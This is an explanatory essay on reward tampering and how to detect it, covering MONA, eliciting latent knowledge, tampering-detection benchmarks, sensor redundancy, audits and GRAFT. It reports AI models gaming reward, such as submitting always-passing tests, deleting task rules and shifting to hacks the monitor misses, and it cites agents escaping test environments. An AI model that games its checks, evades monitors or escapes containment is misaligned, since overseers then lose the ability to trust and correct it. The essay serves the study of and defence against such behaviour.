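A MONA agent will almost always earn less observed reward than an ordinary one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who did not understand such a move would not approve it, so MONA would probably not learn it. But the agent can do more than imitate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, the best MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert, and so is optimal if the expert is. These results concern the reward the designer wrote down, which may be wrong.

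MONA also does not rule out every hack. An agent may take the first step of a trick because it looks useful for some other reason, and later exploit it. A single step can also be harmful. In the programming task, for example, the model could copy the expected answers from its tests into the program in one step. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reproduced the original result and compared five sources of approval, including perfect ratings, noisy ratings and classifiers trained to predict outcomes. With learned approval, the agents never blocked the camera, but they also became much worse at the task. The absence of blocking is weak evidence of safety because these were small pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 PPO steps, and an agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to discover that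 it can block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 unless a developer could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. They thought better monitoring would be enough while the possible harm was limited. Eighteen months later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked an outside company, so the case for MONA may now be stronger.

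### Which designs can work together?

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, the agent scores each predicted future step t by

R(belief state at step t; reward parameters at step k),

and plans as if neither its reward function nor its predictive model would change. Replacing the reward function then gains nothing, and neither does a fake diamond, provided that the reward function reads the beliefs correctly and that both it and the model affect the world only through the agent's actions. A history-based reward function can take the place of the belief-based one.

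Decoupled approval and MONA can also be combined. Decoupled approval already optimises one step at a time, so a designer would only have to ensure that the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. Decoupling would help most when one action is large, such as an instruction that a lower-level controller carries out over many movements, because tampering could then happen within a single step, where MONA alone offers no protection.

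The two pairs are harder to combine because the belief-based agent plans far ahead and is safe only if its objective is right, while the approval agents are safe because training does not reward them for planning ahead. If the wiping robot looked only one step ahead, it would not lift the napkin to earn a later reward for a clear view, unless the overseer approved of lifting it.

Some of these designs have been tested much more than others. The evidence for history-based and belief-based rewards consists of proofs and experiments in a gridworld. Agents using decoupled approval trained for about 100 million steps in REALab, far more than most people could supervise. MONA has worked with a language model, but only on two-step tasks. In all of these experiments, a program or another model supplied the approval.

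Collecting human approval may be practical for some tasks. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier agents that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But the people giving that feedback rated what the agent had just done, which is easier than judging an action it might never take.

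## Can false measurements be detected or made harder to produce?

A developer who still trains on measured outcomes can try to detect false readings or make them harder to produce. Suppose a camera, a scale under the table and a moisture sensor all report that the wiping robot has cleaned up a spill. Measurement tampering detection is the task of deciding whether the spill is really gone or the robot has only changed the readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls the first case a real positive and the second a fake positive.

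### A diamond behind a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the underlying problem with an AI system that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search program picks actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let the diamond disappear while the camera still shows it.

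To forecast the false video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The system therefore contains the information people need, but extracting it is difficult. An obvious approach is to train an extra output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" in cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

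Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers when people can tell what happened, but different answers when tampering fools people. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

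The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, ran a contest for solutions. One strategy in *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail.

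A later essay from the center, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes a narrower test. A program uses cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera. It then checks whether the same reason explains a new case. If the camera is playing a recording, the diamond still appears, but for a different reason.

### Four collections of false successes

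Roger and colleagues studied the problem in experiments with language models. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. Lines of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" then change the list. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of the contents and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other lines rewrite the shine check and the description.

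Each dataset has a trusted part, with simple examples whose readings are always correct, and an untrusted part, whose readings may be wrong. This split imitates a system that first copies human demonstrations, which people understand, and then trains for reward in ways people may not understand. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

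Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict measurements, then tried to turn it into a tampering detector without using ground-truth labels for any untrusted example. They scored each detector by its AUROC at distinguishing real positives from fake ones. As an upper bound, they also trained detectors on the ground-truth labels.

One simple baseline trained a detector only on trusted examples, and another used the prediction model's own confidence. The technique that worked best on most of the datasets, probing for evidence of tampering, trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose readings disagree. If the hardness check indicates a diamond and the other two checks do not, something has probably interfered with some of the readings but not all three. The classifier is meant to also recognise tampering that falsifies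 all three.

The other techniques rely on different clues:

- Dirtiness probing learns to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information that all readings are positive from the model's internal activity, and then trains a classifier on trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict whether all readings are positive, but leaves out untrusted examples where they are not. The model then has less reason to connect signs of tampering with this prediction.

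| Dataset | Readings | Compared with the simple baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vault programs | Shine, hardness, printed description | All four techniques did better |
| Stories about an AI that must make a profit | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The three probing techniques did better |
| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | Evidence and dirtiness probing did better |
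| Correctness of short programs | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No technique did better |

The paper's results section puts all four techniques well below the ceiling on the vault programs, but its summary table lists them as coming close. In *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a forum post on the same work, Roger and colleagues write that no technique came close to matching training on the true answers.

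A plausible explanation for the failure on program correctness is that a program that passes eight tests out of ten usually just has a bug. Disagreement between test results is therefore not evidence of tampering, and the best technique has little to learn from. The model also predicted individual test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the vault readings.

All the examples were fixed in advance, so no agent was learning to evade the detectors. One reader of the forum post also objects that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Roger and colleagues partly concede this. Their approach suits a power plant, where meters can reveal whether an AI is secretly buying electricity instead of generating it, but it would not suit research whose value people can recognise only once it is finished.

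### What have later detectors added?

Progress since 2023 has been uneven. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors that use models' internal activity. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a model can disguise its internal activity, so they instead measure how well a set of trusted examples can account for its output. On image models with backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker), their method averaged 0.93 on a standard defence score, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also did better than earlier methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models built to hide the anomaly. This is indirect evidence about measurement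 tampering, because an agent in training finds its own ways to tamper rather than having them planted by an attacker.

Developers can also measure how accurate their monitors are on more realistic data. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled records of 21 models working on software and research tasks.

It also helps to know when an agent starts to cheat. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a bonus for a planted feature, such as praising its own answer, added to an AI judge's ordinary score. They recorded the bonus and the score separately, so they could identify when hacking began. It began in six of eight settings, between training steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature already correlated with good answers. They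 use these starting points to test an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors for games, simulated robots and other tasks. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These figures are probably too optimistic for most real tasks, because two of the six detectors compare the observed reward with the true objective, and a designer who could measure the true objective could use it as the reward.

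### Three sensors

Redundant sensors can protect a reward well, provided that they don't fail together. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly reports a clean table 1% of the time, and the failures are independent. Then

all three wrong: 0.01³ = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000

at least two wrong: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 1 in 3,400.

The upper line applies if the robot earns reward only when all three sensors detect a clean table, and the lower line if a majority is enough. Requiring all three is safer, but more real successes go unrewarded: about 3% of them if each sensor also fails to recognise a clean table 1% of the time.

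If all three sensors share one weakness, such as a common power supply or perception program, that makes them all wrong 1% of the time, the chance of a false success is 1% under either rule. That is 10,000 times the chance with three independent sensors that must all agree, and about 34 times the chance with three independent sensors and a majority rule. If each sensor still fails 1% of the time but only a tenth of those failures come from a common cause, all three are wrong about 0.1% of the time, which is 1,000 times the figure for independent sensors.

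These rates are for accidental failures, and they would rise as the robot learned to repeat a failure that earns reward. For example, if it learned to cover the spill with a napkin, all three ceiling cameras would miss the spill every time.

Different kinds of sensors are harder to fool at the same time. A scale under the table would still register the liquid beneath the napkin, so to fool it, the robot would also have to push the table up by the right amount. If the robot pushed too much or too little, the camera and scale readings would conflict, and someone could investigate.

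### Locked graders and random audits

Protecting the software is easier than protecting the scene. A developer can run the tests and the grading script on a computer the agent cannot reach, keep some tests secret, and store logs so that the agent can add entries but not change old ones. One detector from Shihab and colleagues uses checksums, short codes that change when a file changes, and traces which programs access the reward computation. It can reveal signal tampering and altered records, but not changes to the scene, such as the napkin.

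A separate reward camera beyond the robot's reach also fails to show what is hidden under a napkin. Re-rendering the scene works only in a simulator, so in a real kitchen someone has to lift the napkin to check.

Nobody can check every wipe, but random audits can still remove the incentive. In the earlier example, the robot earned 300 for wiping and could earn 400 with a napkin. Suppose an auditor checks a share *a* of the attempts and cancels the reward for any covered spill:

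expected reward for the napkin = 400 × (1 − *a*).

This is below 300 only if the auditor checks more than 25% of attempts. If the auditor also deducts 1,600 points for a covered spill, the expected reward falls to 400 − 2,000*a*, and checking more than 5% of attempts is enough.

The calculation assumes that the auditor always finds the spill and that the robot cannot predict the audit. An auditor who only rechecks the camera image will be fooled by the napkin. If both assumptions hold, random audits have an advantage over an automatic detector because they give every trick the same chance of discovery, while a detector may miss the same trick every time.

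Audits work best against repeated, minor tampering. If each act of tampering has a 5% chance of being audited, the chance of catching an agent that tampers 100 times is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An agent that needs to tamper only once has a 5% chance of being caught, and the damage may already be done by then.

### What does a penalty teach?

Penalising the agent for whatever a working detector flags can teach it to tamper in ways the detector misses. In the apple-collecting experiments, an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

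*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A language model earns 1 point for correctly answering a question such as "What color is a banana?" Because of a flaw in the reward, it earns another 0.1 for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor recognises the first three words but not "indeed". Without a penalty, the model learns to use both "actually" and "indeed". If the words the monitor recognises are penalised, "A banana is indeed yellow" scores higher than the plain answer or any other one-word addition, so the model learns to say "indeed" every time.

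The same happened in a more realistic task. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It submitted its solution with a test function and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could cheat by submitting a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping in easier numbers. The monitor caught only the tests that always pass.

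Ordinary training led the model to submit such tests in most attempts. When trained with a penalty, it stopped submitting them but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties have this effect, so their results do not show how common it is. Penalties can also work. When Li and colleagues kept retraining their monitor alongside the agent, use of the forbidden search tool fell to zero. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a behaviour more common, which could help developers predict when a penalty will backfire.

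### Learning the hack where it can be removed

Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from an attempt. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced to confine a capability to one region of a neural network. *Gradient Routing*, a presentation published by FAR.AI, describes confining a model's knowledge of trees by letting words such as "forest" update only a few chosen weights.

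GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Training then works as follows:

1. The model attempts the task with both adapters switched on.
2. If the monitor does not flag an attempt, the update changes both adapters.
3. If the monitor flags it, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, the model trains with only the retain adapter on other tasks, preferably ones that cannot be hacked, so that it learns to work alone.
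5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

A flagged hack still earns its full reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to a hack the monitor misses.

In up to 38% of attempts at the number task, the model with both adapters submitted tests that always pass. After Ward and colleagues removed the forget adapter, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, about as many as with the best alternatives. When both adapters learned from every attempt, the hacking rate was still about 22% after one was removed, so the drop to nearly zero depended on the routing.

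GRAFT also reduced hacking more than any other method in six simple tasks with a model of 135 million parameters. For these tasks, Ward and colleagues changed step 4 to penalise flagged attempts, because suitable tasks without hacks were hard to design.

Their largest experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the labels identified only a fifth of those. When prompted to hack, the trained model did so on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings did so on roughly 30%. A developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction, however. Without the prompt, most methods had hacking rates below about 5%, so the comparison was less informative. Each method also had only one training run.

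It is less clear why GRAFT suppresses hacks that the monitor misses, since those still update the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, a model that already earns full reward from a detected hack gains little by finding another. Second, the forget adapter may already make undetected hacks likely, so that they cause only small updates. Third, the forget adapter may already contain features useful for hacking, and so absorb most of what the model learns from undetected hacks. The first reason fits the number task, where undetected hacks never spread, but it cannot explain the imitation experiment, where the model learned from fixed recordings. The evidence for the other two is weak.

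The method can fail if the model hacks in every attempt, because it has no honest successes to learn from. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty. Without the extra training in step 4, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six simple tasks, but it hardly changed in the number task.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiments as limited to "small models and simple monitors". The reinforcement-learning tests used rule-based monitors and models of up to 8 billion parameters, which gave a single response per task. Many developers would use a language model as the monitor, and its blind spots may be less regular than those of a rule-based one. GRAFT also needs some detected hacks to learn from.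 A variant that works without labelled hacks, described in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, suppressed only about 63% of hacking.

### Can isolation keep up with capability?

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter doubt that locks and encryption would stop a sufficiently capable agent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu favour installing many independent sensors, but expect that this may fail against a system that can carry out complex plans. They also think it is dangerous to rely on adding sensors faster than one's own AI can find ways around them.

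Recent failures of isolation had more ordinary causes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic blames its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It has since worked on both containment and alignment. Better isolation could have prevented these incidents, but they show that isolation can fail long before an agent is capable enough to escape a properly secured environment.

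Isolating the grader cannot fully protect the wiping robot's reward from manipulation, regardless of how capable the robot is. The developer can prevent the robot from accessing the grader, but the robot has to touch the table to wipe it, and this also lets it cover the table with a napkin. Another layer of protection has to address false measurements produced this way.

As with several sensors, if layers of checks fail independently, the chance of fooling all of them is the product of the chances of fooling each one. A locked grader, a scale and a random audit have little in common, so a trick that defeats one will often fail against another and leave evidence. Three monitors built from the same language model may all miss the same trick. Training can also create a shared weakness, because an agent trained against every check learns whatever passes all of them. Ward and colleagues suggest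 using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. A developer can also keep one check out of training. In the number task, such a check would have revealed the deleted rules that the monitor missed.

Checks made after an action cannot prevent irreversible harm from that action. For such actions, Roger and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict the readings in advance and looking for signs of tampering before anyone carries out the plan. This adds little protection if the predictor fails in the same cases where the agent is dangerous, which could happen if the two collude.
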